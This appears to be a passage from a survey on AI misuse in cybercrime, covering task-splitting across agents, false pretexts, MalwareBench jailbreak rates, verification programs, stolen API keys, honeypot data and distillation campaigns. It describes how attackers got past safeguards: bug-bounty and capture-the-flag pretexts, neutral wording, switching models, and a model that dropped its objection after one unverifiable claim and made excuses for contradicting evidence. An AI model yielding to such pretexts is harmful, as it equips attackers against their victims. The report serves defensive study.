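A filter that checks each request separately never has more evidence than the second row of the table shows. If it refuses the building block, it refuses about 1,000 honest users for each malware author, and if it allows it, the malware author gets all four parts in turn. A filter that uses all four requests together has a much better basis for a decision. In practice, the evidence builds up more slowly than in the table because the requests aren't independent. An honest developer writing a backup program also needs several of these parts.

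The ScopeCreep developer removed this advantage by switching accounts, since each new account started again at the top of the table. In the October case, the Russian-speaking user had only a few accounts and kept returning to the same code, which OpenAI took as a sign of ongoing development.

Cisco Talos found a toolkit, Hephaestus, that divided break-ins among more than a dozen specialised AI agents and 15 written procedures. Its operators gave no agent the whole objective, so no single agent's task looked like a complete attack. Talos found little or no sign that the models had refused, and the operators broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia.

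### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

A study of 832 banned accounts by Guru and colleagues gives some idea of how common different kinds of abuse are among the users Anthropic catches, which case studies can't show. Automated safeguards or investigators had identified the accounts, which broke Anthropic's rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each user had done, extracted the attack techniques from the summaries and matched them to MITRE's catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

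| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Obfuscation, or disguising files and code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of these users wanted help with preparation, and relatively few used Claude to move around inside a network they had broken into. About 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands as well as write programs. That figure may partly reflect the sample, which included only accounts with enough detail to classify. A coding agent's long sessions probably contain more detail than a short chat.

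The study also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up three signals: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole result zero. Guru and colleagues added the signals so that a case could still draw attention when one was missing or unknown.

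In this example, each signal gets 0 to 10 points, which is simpler than the real scale. The first user below is a criminal who has built working malware but has no known victim. The second is an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a program that could spread by itself.

| Case | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal with no known victim | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
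| Accidental creator | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 |

Addition brings both cases to an investigator's attention, whereas multiplication would hide them. But the sum is the same for the criminal and the person who meant no harm, so it isn't enough on its own for deciding who deserves a ban. Guru and colleagues describe the score as a measure of concern, not a prediction that an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Better detection may have contributed to this rise. The figure also depends on where the researchers drew the line between low and medium risk, because a small general rise in scores can move many accounts across it. The requests themselves also changed, which is another reason to think at least some of the increase is real. The development of attack tools fell by 12%, while searches for user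 accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. Users who moved between computers inside a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The number of techniques was a much weaker indicator of risk. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many.

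### False pretexts

In the Talos logs, users who claimed permission often said they owned the system under attack, which the model usually could not check. Others said the work was for a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into practice systems. One user saved a general claim of authorisation in the assistant's memory so that it applied to every later session.

Some models objected, but often too late. One user asked for a tool to test a home network's protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it stops responding. The model asked about the target and wrote the tool after the user explained. It began to object only when the user wanted help with a large number of connected devices. The user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model continued to object, but it had already provided the basic functions.

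A single claim from the user could also lead the model to drop an objection. In one case, involving mass email rather than malware, the model objected that a plan to contact people who had never signed up was "phishing-adjacent". The user replied that these people were former members of the user's own website. The model then withdrew its objection and offered an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted the claim.

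Refusals were inconsistent even for the same person. When one Portuguese-speaking operator asked to run an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, against a live website, the model refused to proceed without written authorisation. In other conversations, the operator briefly said that they owned the site or server, and active attacks followed, including a run through about 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked.

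A user's claim to be doing bug-bounty work can also be true. Talos recovered the files of another user, a bug-bounty hunter who had listed the systems open to testing, the excluded systems and the payment for each type of flaw. The model helped produce more than 40 findings, and the work appeared legitimate to Talos. A provider that refused everyone who mentioned a bug bounty would have stopped this researcher too.

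*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) describes similar pretexts found in Google's own logs. A China-linked user asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the user had already broken into. Gemini declined, but it gave useful information after the user presented the question as part of a capture-the-flag contest. The user then used this pretext repeatedly. An Iranian state-backed group posed as a student with a final project or as the author of a paper on security.

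Google closed the accounts and used the conversations to train both its filters and Gemini to refuse such requests. It acknowledged that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. The Iranian group pasted in a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, a mistake that made its campaign easier for Google to disrupt.

Attackers continued to use pretexts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who told Gemini to act as a security expert and invented a research project around that role. Each of these pretexts relies on the model accepting a purpose it cannot verify. Reading the text more closely helps only when the user's story contradicts itself, as the story about the home network eventually did.

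### Refusal rates in the laboratory

*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models refuse openly malicious requests. Its benchmark, MalwareBench, contains 320 requests that experts wrote by hand, covering purposes such as stealing information and damaging systems. The researchers also rewrote each request with 11 known jailbreak methods, which gave 3,520 further prompts. They tested 29 models, most from 2024 or earlier.

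On average, the models refused 60.93% of the plain requests. The refusal rate for the jailbreak prompts is 39.92% in the paper's summary but averages 49.65% in its detailed results, so jailbreaks reduced refusals by either 21 or 11 percentage points. The measured rate for jailbreak prompts also varied with the judge, averaging 63% when GPT-4o mini graded the answers and 41% when Llama 3.3 did.

The table gives the refusal rates for the jailbreak prompts on six of the models, averaged over three judges.

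| Model | Refused |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 77.3% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5% |
| Mistral Large | 29.8% |

The most effective method replaced malicious-sounding words with harmless ones, and the models refused only 31.92% of these prompts. The operators of Hephaestus also preferred neutral wording. This agreement suggests that the models in the benchmark relied heavily on vocabulary to recognise malware. The models refused detailed requests more often than vague ones (66.70% compared with 47.49%), perhaps because the details made the purpose clearer.

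Li and colleagues used language models to grade answers that were not refusals, from 1 for irrelevant text to 4 for well-developed code that meets the request. Small models often scored 1 because they had not understood the task. The judges read the code, and the best of them exactly matched human experts' grades in only 68% of cases. MalwareBench has no harmless requests for comparison, and it does not measure the split tasks that OpenAI and Talos describe, since every prompt contains the whole request.

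These rates are now mainly of historical interest, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in a 2026 test that included cyberattacks. But that test did not measure refusal rates, so its results can't be compared directly with those of MalwareBench.

### Novel capabilities and practical help

When OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had found no novel capability, it was comparing a model's answers with public resources. The finding does not cover how quickly a person could have found and combined those resources, or whether they would have managed it at all. OpenAI itself thought the ScopeCreep developer was trying to work faster.

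In one case in the Talos logs, a French-speaking operator with limited programming skills used AI to turn public research on a known software flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and access keys. Talos saw no evidence of original research into vulnerabilities, so by OpenAI's standard the operator had probably gained nothing novel. But the system had a list of 9,180 possible targets, and the names of the collected files suggest that it took data from 54.

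Anthropic makes a stronger claim about unskilled users in *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). It says that work inside a compromised network used to require technical knowledge, and that AI can now do this work for less sophisticated attackers. The least skilled users in the study used about 16 techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between a user's skill and the rest of the risk score, which means that skill accounted for about 8% of its variation.

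Talos, by contrast, concluded that skill largely determines what an attacker achieves with AI. Skilled users built much more effective systems than novices, whose tools technically worked but had limited functions. Novices also struggled to repair or improve their tools. The user with the Android televisions could not fix the tool without persuading the model to help again.

These conclusions are compatible because Anthropic scored how worrying a user's activity was, while Talos examined how well the resulting tools worked. A novice can now attempt almost as many techniques as an expert and still carry them out badly. None of the companies could observe what the same people would have done without AI, so how much it helped them remains uncertain.

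By May 2026 there was also evidence of something closer to a novel capability. Google found criminals planning to use a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The flaw let anyone with a valid password bypass the second login check in a widely used administration tool. Google had high confidence that an AI model, probably not Gemini, had helped to find and exploit the flaw. Google worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan.

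Google's evidence came from the script's style, including its many explanatory comments and an invented severity rating. This is better evidence that AI wrote the script than that AI found the flaw. Google argues, however, that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a type that language models detect well and conventional scanners often miss. OpenAI's finding may well have been right for the accounts it investigated in 2025, but it no longer reliably describes what attackers can get from AI.

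### Refusing by purpose or by content

A provider can decide whether to fulfil a request by its stated purpose or by its content. Suppose a user asks for a program that encrypts every file in a folder. A provider that goes by stated purpose helps if the user mentions backups and refuses if the user mentions ransom, so a dishonest user can get the program by lying. Lying doesn't help if the provider goes by content, but it then also refuses users who really are making backups.

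Companies combine these approaches. In the October cases, OpenAI's models refused requests that were clearly malicious and had no legitimate use, but answered many that could have served legitimate or malicious purposes. Rules on content are easiest to justify for programs such as ransomware, which few people need to create, even for defence. In September 2025, Anthropic added a section to its rules that prohibits breaking into computers and networks, but it continues to support work that strengthens security (Anthropic, 2025).

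A model can also give a partial answer to a dual-use request. In one of the Talos logs, the model agreed to confirm possible flaws by reading data but refused to change or delete anything on the live system. This works when the harmless and harmful steps are easy to separate, but not when the safe part is already most of what the attacker needs, as with the denial-of-service tool. An attacker can also take the partial answer to a less restrictive model. Another user in the logs switched models after the first refused to look for flaws in an app on Telegram, and the second model went ahead.

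For its most capable models, Anthropic has moved towards judging requests by their content. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the company's generally available models "block most cyber work". False pretexts are much less useful as a result, since a filter can block the work whatever reason the user gives. This blocking also stops many honest professionals, so Anthropic and OpenAI now relax some restrictions for people who prove who they are.

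### Verified access for defenders

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the need for it with a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", where the user may want to repair the code or may have taken it from someone else. Individuals who verify their identity can use the models with fewer interruptions, but the programme still prohibits creating or spreading malware, stealing data and testing systems without authorisation.

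In April OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can analyse a compiled program without its source code. Only customers in the highest tiers could use it. OpenAI warned that it might restrict access where it could not see how customers used the model, for example when they reached it through another company's platform or did not let OpenAI store their data. It also gave the model to the American and British government AI institutes so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

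Anthropic's programme began in spring 2026 and has had three tiers since October. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and a red team is a group that plays the attacker.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
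| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

The required proof increases with the risk. An individual needs a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. A security firm that wants Red Team Access can show an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm can instead show that it has existed for at least a year, has public information about its services, has two certified testers and has done recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

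All tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Most participants have to let Anthropic store their data so that it can look for misuse. They also have to protect their accounts, for example by replacing API keys at least every seven days, because anyone who stole a key would gain the participant's extra access. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer permit long-lived keys.

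Verification addresses a weakness that refusal training can't. The provider still doesn't know whether a target has agreed to a test, but it knows whom to hold responsible if the target hasn't. Splitting a task into parts also helps an attacker less when one identified customer sends them all and the provider keeps the records. The obvious remaining risks are dishonest participants and stolen accounts.

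### Complaints from legitimate researchers

Security professionals complain both that the filters stop harmless work and that verification is too weak. The red-team specialist Graham Helton describes both problems in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026). In April 2026 Claude Code blocked him when he asked about new settings in Git, a program for tracking changes to code. He applied to Anthropic's programme, and within days Anthropic approved him for dual-use work. The approval came with a warning that he still could not write ransomware, but Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote it for him.

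Helton concluded that the verification "wasn't exactly robust" and that the remaining limits were only loosely enforced. One person's test can't show how often those limits fail, but it shows that approval could remove a safeguard that was supposed to stay in place. His experience predates the three tiers and the stricter proof required for offensive work, so the current programme may work better.

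In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the blogger Sebastian van de Meer (2026) describes a milder case from September, when a filter interrupted his session with Claude Opus 5.5 and the older Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic's notice acknowledged that the stronger safeguards "can sometimes flag non-cybersecurity work" and said that the company was working to reduce such mistakes. Van de Meer points out that the filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user has never seen can trigger them. Switching to a weaker model at least lets the user continue, unlike an outright refusal.

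In November 2026 a developer's complaint about Claude Code received more than 500 votes on the technology forum Hacker News. He had asked it to look for simple security flaws in his own project. According to KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The developer finished it with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. KIberblick cautions that this is one person's experience and that the developer did not name the Claude model he had used.

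Anthropic's rules explicitly allow research on systems that the user owns or operates, and its *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule. Anthropic also tells customers that they don't need verification to review code or repair known flaws. The developer's case suggests that the filters do not always follow this distinction. The company warns that even approved participants may be refused some permitted work. OpenAI also acknowledges that restrictions have "created friction for good-faith work".

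The companies have not published false-positive rates for these cyber filters, so outsiders cannot tell whether the complaints describe rare mistakes or a large share of ordinary security work. Users can also switch models, as the developer with his own project and the criminal who wanted to attack Telegram apps both did. Strict filters on one company's models therefore prevent the most harm when those models are much more capable than the alternatives, which is also when mistaken blocks hurt defenders most.

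## Open servers, stolen keys and resold access, since 2024

In May 2024 the cloud-security company Sysdig introduced the term LLMjacking for the use of someone else's model access, usually through a stolen key or an unprotected server. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who entered a web server through a flaw catalogued in 2021 and copied the owner's cloud credentials. Their script could check credentials for ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. It tested what each credential allowed and, where possible, whether the owner was recording prompts, without sending the models any real questions.

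Brucato also found signs of a reverse proxy, a server that accepts customers' requests and forwards them using keys it has stored. A seller can use one to serve many customers without revealing the stolen keys to them.

The owner of the account pays for all of this. Brucato calculated the worst case for Claude 2 on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Each region could process 500,000 tokens a minute at an average price of $0.016 per thousand, and a thief could use four regions at once:

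500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

That figure is the maximum possible charge, not an actual bill. By September it had passed $100,000 a day because newer models such as Claude 3 Opus cost more.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes how the thieves used the access. The company recorded more than 85,000 requests over several months, including 61,000 within three hours on 11 July. About 95% of the prompts were role-play, most of it sexual. One user at a Russian university wanted help with a project on a chatbot for timetables and grades. Amazon had restricted its services in Russia, so this user could not easily have bought the same access.

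Sysdig could read these prompts only because some thieves had not checked whether logging was on. More careful thieves avoided accounts with logging, and by the summer some were switching it off. The prompts therefore probably under-represent serious criminal use, although the amount of role-play suggests that much of the demand came from people who just wanted to use a model without paying or without being banned.

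### Searches for open servers

Honeypots record an earlier stage, when someone is still looking for access. GreyNoise, a company that studies internet scanning, captured 91,403 sessions on imitation Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 80,469 came from two IP addresses over eleven days from 28 December, in a single search for at least 73 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Ollama can't run those three on a user's own hardware, and GreyNoise concluded that the searcher was looking for misconfigured proxies that would let a stranger use the owner's paid access.

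Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that secures AI agents, ran decoys of four programs from 22 February to 3 June 2026. They included LiteLLM, which gives an operator a single connection to many providers' models and stores the keys for them. About 60,000 requests from 235 addresses only checked whether a server was answering or which version it ran. About 31,000 more, from about a thousand addresses, read the list of available models. One visitor sent a greeting to each of eight models 2,619 times. Another sent a greeting to 31 models in about 23,000 requests and tried 40 keys, including the default key, which some owners never change.

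Elzer and colleagues ran four copies of a decoy called Ollure, which recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses in the 84 days to 20 September 2026. About 79% were only requests for the software version or for information about the models. About 56,000 interactions went to the endpoints that process text, and the table classifies the prompts among these.

| Type of prompt | Number |
|---|---|
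| Sums | 31,703 |
| Other short text, such as "ping" | 7,186 |
| Repeating a given word or number | 5,687 |
| Questions about the model or the system behind it | 4,148 |
| Greetings | 2,988 |
| General knowledge and creative writing | 2,008 |
| Reversing a string of letters | 1,536 |
| Empty | 182 |
| Remembering a word until the next message | 144 |
| Asking for earlier messages | 138 |
| Writing code | 51 |
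| Giving the model a role as an assistant | 29 |
| Forbidden content, such as drug recipes | 19 |

These three projects can't show whether scanning grew during the year, because GreyNoise counted sessions while the other two counted requests, and the projects imitated different software. A few visitors also dominate the totals. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single Ollure decoy, more than a fifth of all requests to the four decoys.

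### What a greeting reveals about intent

A scanning program can check that a server is running a working model by asking it to multiply 7 by 8. The program already knows the answer, so nobody has to read the reply. Asking the model's name helps to establish what the access is worth. A greeting reveals less, but it takes almost no effort to send and rarely sets off an alarm.

Search engines for internet-connected devices, such as Shodan and Censys, also contact every server they can find, as do academics and bug-bounty hunters. Their first message may be identical to a thief's, so its content is little help in telling them apart. GreyNoise attributed the large search it recorded to a professional criminal, even though the questions were harmless, because both addresses behind it had a history of exploiting software flaws. In the same period, visitors from 62 addresses in 27 countries tried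 to make the decoys connect to outside servers, which is a real exploitation technique, but GreyNoise thought they were probably researchers.

Zenity leaned towards seeing the traffic it received as malicious, partly because other security firms had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. That is reasonable evidence, though an address can change hands, and a firm may have flagged one for harmless scanning. Elzer and colleagues were more cautious and did not treat all uninvited traffic as malicious.

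Ollure's total of 290,887 should therefore not be read as a count of attacks. The decoys had no model to produce forbidden answers, so the 19 forbidden requests, about one in every 2,900 prompts, don't show that intruders have little interest in such answers. Sysdig's prompts are better evidence than the honeypots of how people use stolen access. The honeypots are more useful for judging how systematically others look for access.

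### Rarer attacks on the Ollure decoys

A small part of Ollure's traffic was hostile. In 55 requests, visitors entered a file path in place of a model name, hoping to reach password files, cloud credentials or private keys. Others tried to install a program that mines cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. Visitors also made 501 requests to download "abliterated" models, whose makers have altered the weights to remove refusals. A successful download would let the visitor run an uncensored model on someone else's hardware.

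Some visitors tried to change what the server's users would receive. In 29 cases they gave a new model the name of a well-known one, perhaps so that people would use the altered version by mistake. Another 27 requests contained what Elzer and colleagues call begware, instructions telling the model to ask its users for a bitcoin donation. In five requests, visitors tried to install a character named Drakonchik, an AI "with a soul" that was supposed to recruit students for a research organisation.

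The decoys also received 172 system prompts instructing the model to present itself as one of two stronger models, Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2. Elzer and colleagues do not explain the purpose. A reseller may have wanted to sell a cheap model as an expensive one.

According to the same paper, Shodan listed nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers, and another research group counted 152,137 over 362 days.

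### Theft and resale

Many stolen keys come from public code, websites and phone apps where their owners left them. Anthropic found that frkoo, the criminal who had exposed his own staging server, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for secrets. Thieves also target programs that store many keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that thieves regularly take keys from two such programs, One API and New API, which are popular with people whose governments censor the internet.

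A thief can sell a stolen key or use it. Using it also hides the thief, because the provider logs the requests under the owner's account. In spring 2026 one French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's own software found keys in publicly available software packages, checked that they worked and rotated among them, so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. In another case Anthropic describes, criminals used a single stolen key for about three weeks.

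The resale business had become organised by 2024. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. Its members collected customers' credentials from public sources, got into accounts on services including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, and altered what those services would produce. They then resold access with instructions for making forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and sold them, often at several price levels; and users.

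In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, written for the company Pillar Security, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a similar division of labour around open servers. They connect a scanning network to silver.inc, a marketplace that offered access to models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Infrastructure linked to the marketplace tested servers two to eight hours after public scans had found them. The site advertised on Discord and Telegram, accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency, and was still operating when they published in January 2026.

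Pillar's decoys captured 35,000 sessions, but Cohen and Fogel attribute them to several groups. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate search for servers that connect models to files and databases. The link between the scanners and the shop rests partly on timing, but a shop that only read public scan results would show the same timing. One of GreyNoise's two busy addresses lies in the block of 256 addresses that Cohen and Fogel associate with silver.inc. This gives the link some support, but a hosting company can rent addresses in one block to unrelated customers.

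Buyers in this market often can't tell what they are getting. Anthropic investigated a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude. The group sent customers' questions to a different model and used the software they had installed to steal their Anthropic credentials for sale to other resellers. Google found that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as a custom-built, privately hosted AI for hackers, ran on commercial models, including Gemini.

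### Distillation through false accounts

The largest known use of such account networks is to copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a strong "teacher" model. Developers routinely distill their own models, or other companies' models with permission. Anthropic objects to companies that do it covertly through false accounts. In September 2026 it attributed such campaigns to seven Chinese AI developers and gave counts for five of them.

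| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals in the table cover periods too different in length to rank the companies by intensity. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks come to about 860,000 a day, more than three times Moonshot's average. Anthropic gave no count for SenseTime or MiniMax. It accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such transcripts.

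These purchases help explain the low prices in the resale market. A reseller can charge a customer for access and then sell the customer's conversations to a laboratory as training data. Some resellers save the conversations without telling anyone.

Spreading requests over many accounts makes a campaign harder to notice. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, but it used more than 3,500 accounts, so each sent at most about 860 requests a day on average, or fewer than one a minute. A programmer with a coding agent could send as many. Moonshot sent even fewer per account. In one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, about 56 each. A rate limit on single accounts would not have stopped either campaign.

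The requests in that ten-day period came from Moonshot's own customers. According to Anthropic, the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, but Moonshot forwarded their questions to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same to some customers who used coding tools. One Kimi user, an engineer at a large state-owned company, had entered internal code and working passwords from several Chinese firms, so Anthropic received secrets that their owners had not meant to send it.

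The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has asked American politicians to act. They have also changed quickly. In February, Anthropic claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In June, it told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September figure for Alibaba is five times as high, for a period that partly overlaps the earlier one. Continued traffic could account for much of the rise, since 3 million exchanges a day would add the difference in less than six weeks. Anthropic states its attributions with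 high confidence, but outsiders can't check the account data behind them.

Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang published their article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". The News International reported in *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) that the Chinese government in July rejected the Trump administration's accusation that Moonshot had illegally used Anthropic's technology. On 9 September, the day before Anthropic's long report, the Commerce Ministry responded to a joint warning by several American agencies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson who called the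 allegations groundless and distillation a neutral method that American companies also use.

This reply answers a charge that Anthropic does not make, since the company accepts distillation as a method. It does not address whether the false accounts existed or who controlled them. The practice also occurs outside China. Google attributed attempts to copy Gemini to companies and researchers around the world. It described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to obtain the model's full reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised that campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning.

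### Authentication and replacement of keys

The simplest defence is to require a login on every server, as Cohen and Fogel recommend. That would turn away most of the visitors the honeypots recorded, because they were looking for servers without one. But the owner has to set up the login, and may be a hobbyist who doesn't know the server is public. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but it can be exposed when someone changes that setting to reach it from elsewhere. LiteLLM leaves authentication to the owner, and some owners choose a key that anyone could guess. Software makers could spare owners much of this work by requiring a strong login from the start.

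A login does not stop someone with a valid key. Companies can search their own code, apps and software packages for exposed keys, as thieves already do, and cancel any they find. Every program that uses a cancelled key stops working until someone installs a new one. A shop with one AI assistant may need ten minutes to replace its key, while a company with fifty products may hesitate for days before cancelling one.

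Replacing keys regularly limits the damage even if nobody notices a theft. The criminals who used one stolen key for three weeks would have lost access within a week if its owner had replaced it every seven days, as Anthropic requires of participants in its verification programme. Replacement fails if the thief still has access to the owner's computer. Anthropic describes malware, disguised as tools for cheap model access, that kept collecting new credentials after victims had reset the old ones.

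### Spending limits

A spending limit caps the owner's loss, but it can also let a thief interrupt the owner's service. If the furniture shop had a limit of $100 a day, a thief spending $32 a minute, Brucato's worst case, would reach it in just over three minutes, and the shop's assistant would stop working until the next day. A higher limit would keep the assistant running longer but allow a larger loss. An alert, set for example at twice the usual hourly spending, gives the owner a chance to cancel the key before the thief reaches the limit, if someone sees the alert in time.

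Limits on individual keys also work poorly against thieves who have many keys. A thief with 500 stolen keys could spend $20 a day on each, or $10,000 a day in total, without reaching a $100 daily limit on any of them. The hacktivist who rotated keys also benefited from spreading use across accounts, since a small increase in one customer's bill can look like normal growth.

Owners of open servers may have reason to limit use even when they run models on their own hardware, because Ollama can also pass requests to paid cloud models. Visitors to Ollure named such models in more than 9,600 prompts.

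### Identity checks, account linking and bans

Anthropic's identity checks cover suspected resale and use from countries where it does not offer its products, such as China, Russia and Iran. Account holders who don't comply lose access. This makes false accounts harder to open, but criminals already have ways around identity checks elsewhere. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that automated the opening of verified accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces. The group also lured people to imitation verification pages, where they completed a genuine identity check and the group took over the verified session. Even when a real person completes the check, someone else may use the account.

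Strict checks burden customers who have no accepted document or don't want to give a copy to an AI company, and everyone in an unsupported country. Some of them turn to resellers. The user at the Russian university had an ordinary project but no legal access, and a reseller might have recorded the whole project. Strict checks may therefore send more harmless users, and their private data, into the market that the checks are meant to shrink.

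Banning individual accounts does little against an organisation that has spares. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to act against all the accounts that metadata connects to one organisation. This should disrupt a large campaign much more, because the organisation has to rebuild everything at once.

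Linking accounts can identify a reseller more easily than it can identify the reseller's customers. Some accounts in Alibaba's replacement pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account's membership in the pool did not show who had sent a given request. Banning the whole pool may also cut off ordinary people who bought access from the same reseller, some of whom may not have known they were breaking the provider's rules. The problem is worse with stolen keys because the account belongs to the victim. If the provider closes it, the victim loses a working service and the thief moves to another key.

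### Lawsuits and shared indicators

In December 2024 Microsoft took Storm-2139 to court in Virginia, suing ten unidentified people, and the court allowed it to seize a website that the group depended on. After the filings became public in January 2025, members began to blame one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. The company later named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

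The case shows that a lawsuit can produce evidence a provider would not find in its own logs. Microsoft considers the seizure an effective disruption but gives no figures for abuse before and after it. The case required a large company's legal department, and few victims of a stolen key could afford to bring one like it. Members of the group also published the lawyers' personal details and photographs. A judgment in Virginia may have little effect on a defendant in Iran.

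Sharing indicators takes much less effort. GreyNoise, Zenity and Pillar all published internet addresses that defenders can block, and Anthropic passes technical details to other AI companies. Such lists go out of date quickly. Neither of the two addresses behind GreyNoise's big search in January is among the ten busiest that Zenity recorded from February to June, although this may be partly because their decoys attracted different visitors. Blocking all 256 addresses in a range, as Cohen and Fogel advise for silver.inc, makes it harder for an attacker to switch to a nearby address but may also block innocent customers of the same hosting company.

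GreyNoise also suggests alerts for typical test questions, such as how many states the United States has. Such a question is a useful warning when an unknown address sends it to a company's internal server, but less useful on a public homework assistant, where it probably comes from a child.

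## Trained filters on requests and answers, since 2025

In January 2025 Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper on training filters against universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a forbidden area. At the time, its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model usually relied on refusal training alone. The paper concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A beginner trying to make one would need many detailed answers and could not easily tell which were correct.

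### Filters made from written rules

The "constitution" in the name is a list, in ordinary language, of what a filter should allow and block. Anthropic's announcement, also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

Language models then produce most of the training data. A model without refusal training writes requests for every category on the list, then answers them. Other steps translate and reword these examples, put them in the style of known jailbreaks and generate new attacks. The researchers also add harmless requests written by contractors, so that the filter learns what to let through. To cover a new danger, they change the rules and generate new examples, without first collecting real attacks. Larger filters, more examples and more kinds of rewording generally improved detection.

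The method trains two filters. The input filter checks the request and also learns to block attempts to set up a code for the answer. After each token the model writes, the output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read a harmless answer as it is written.

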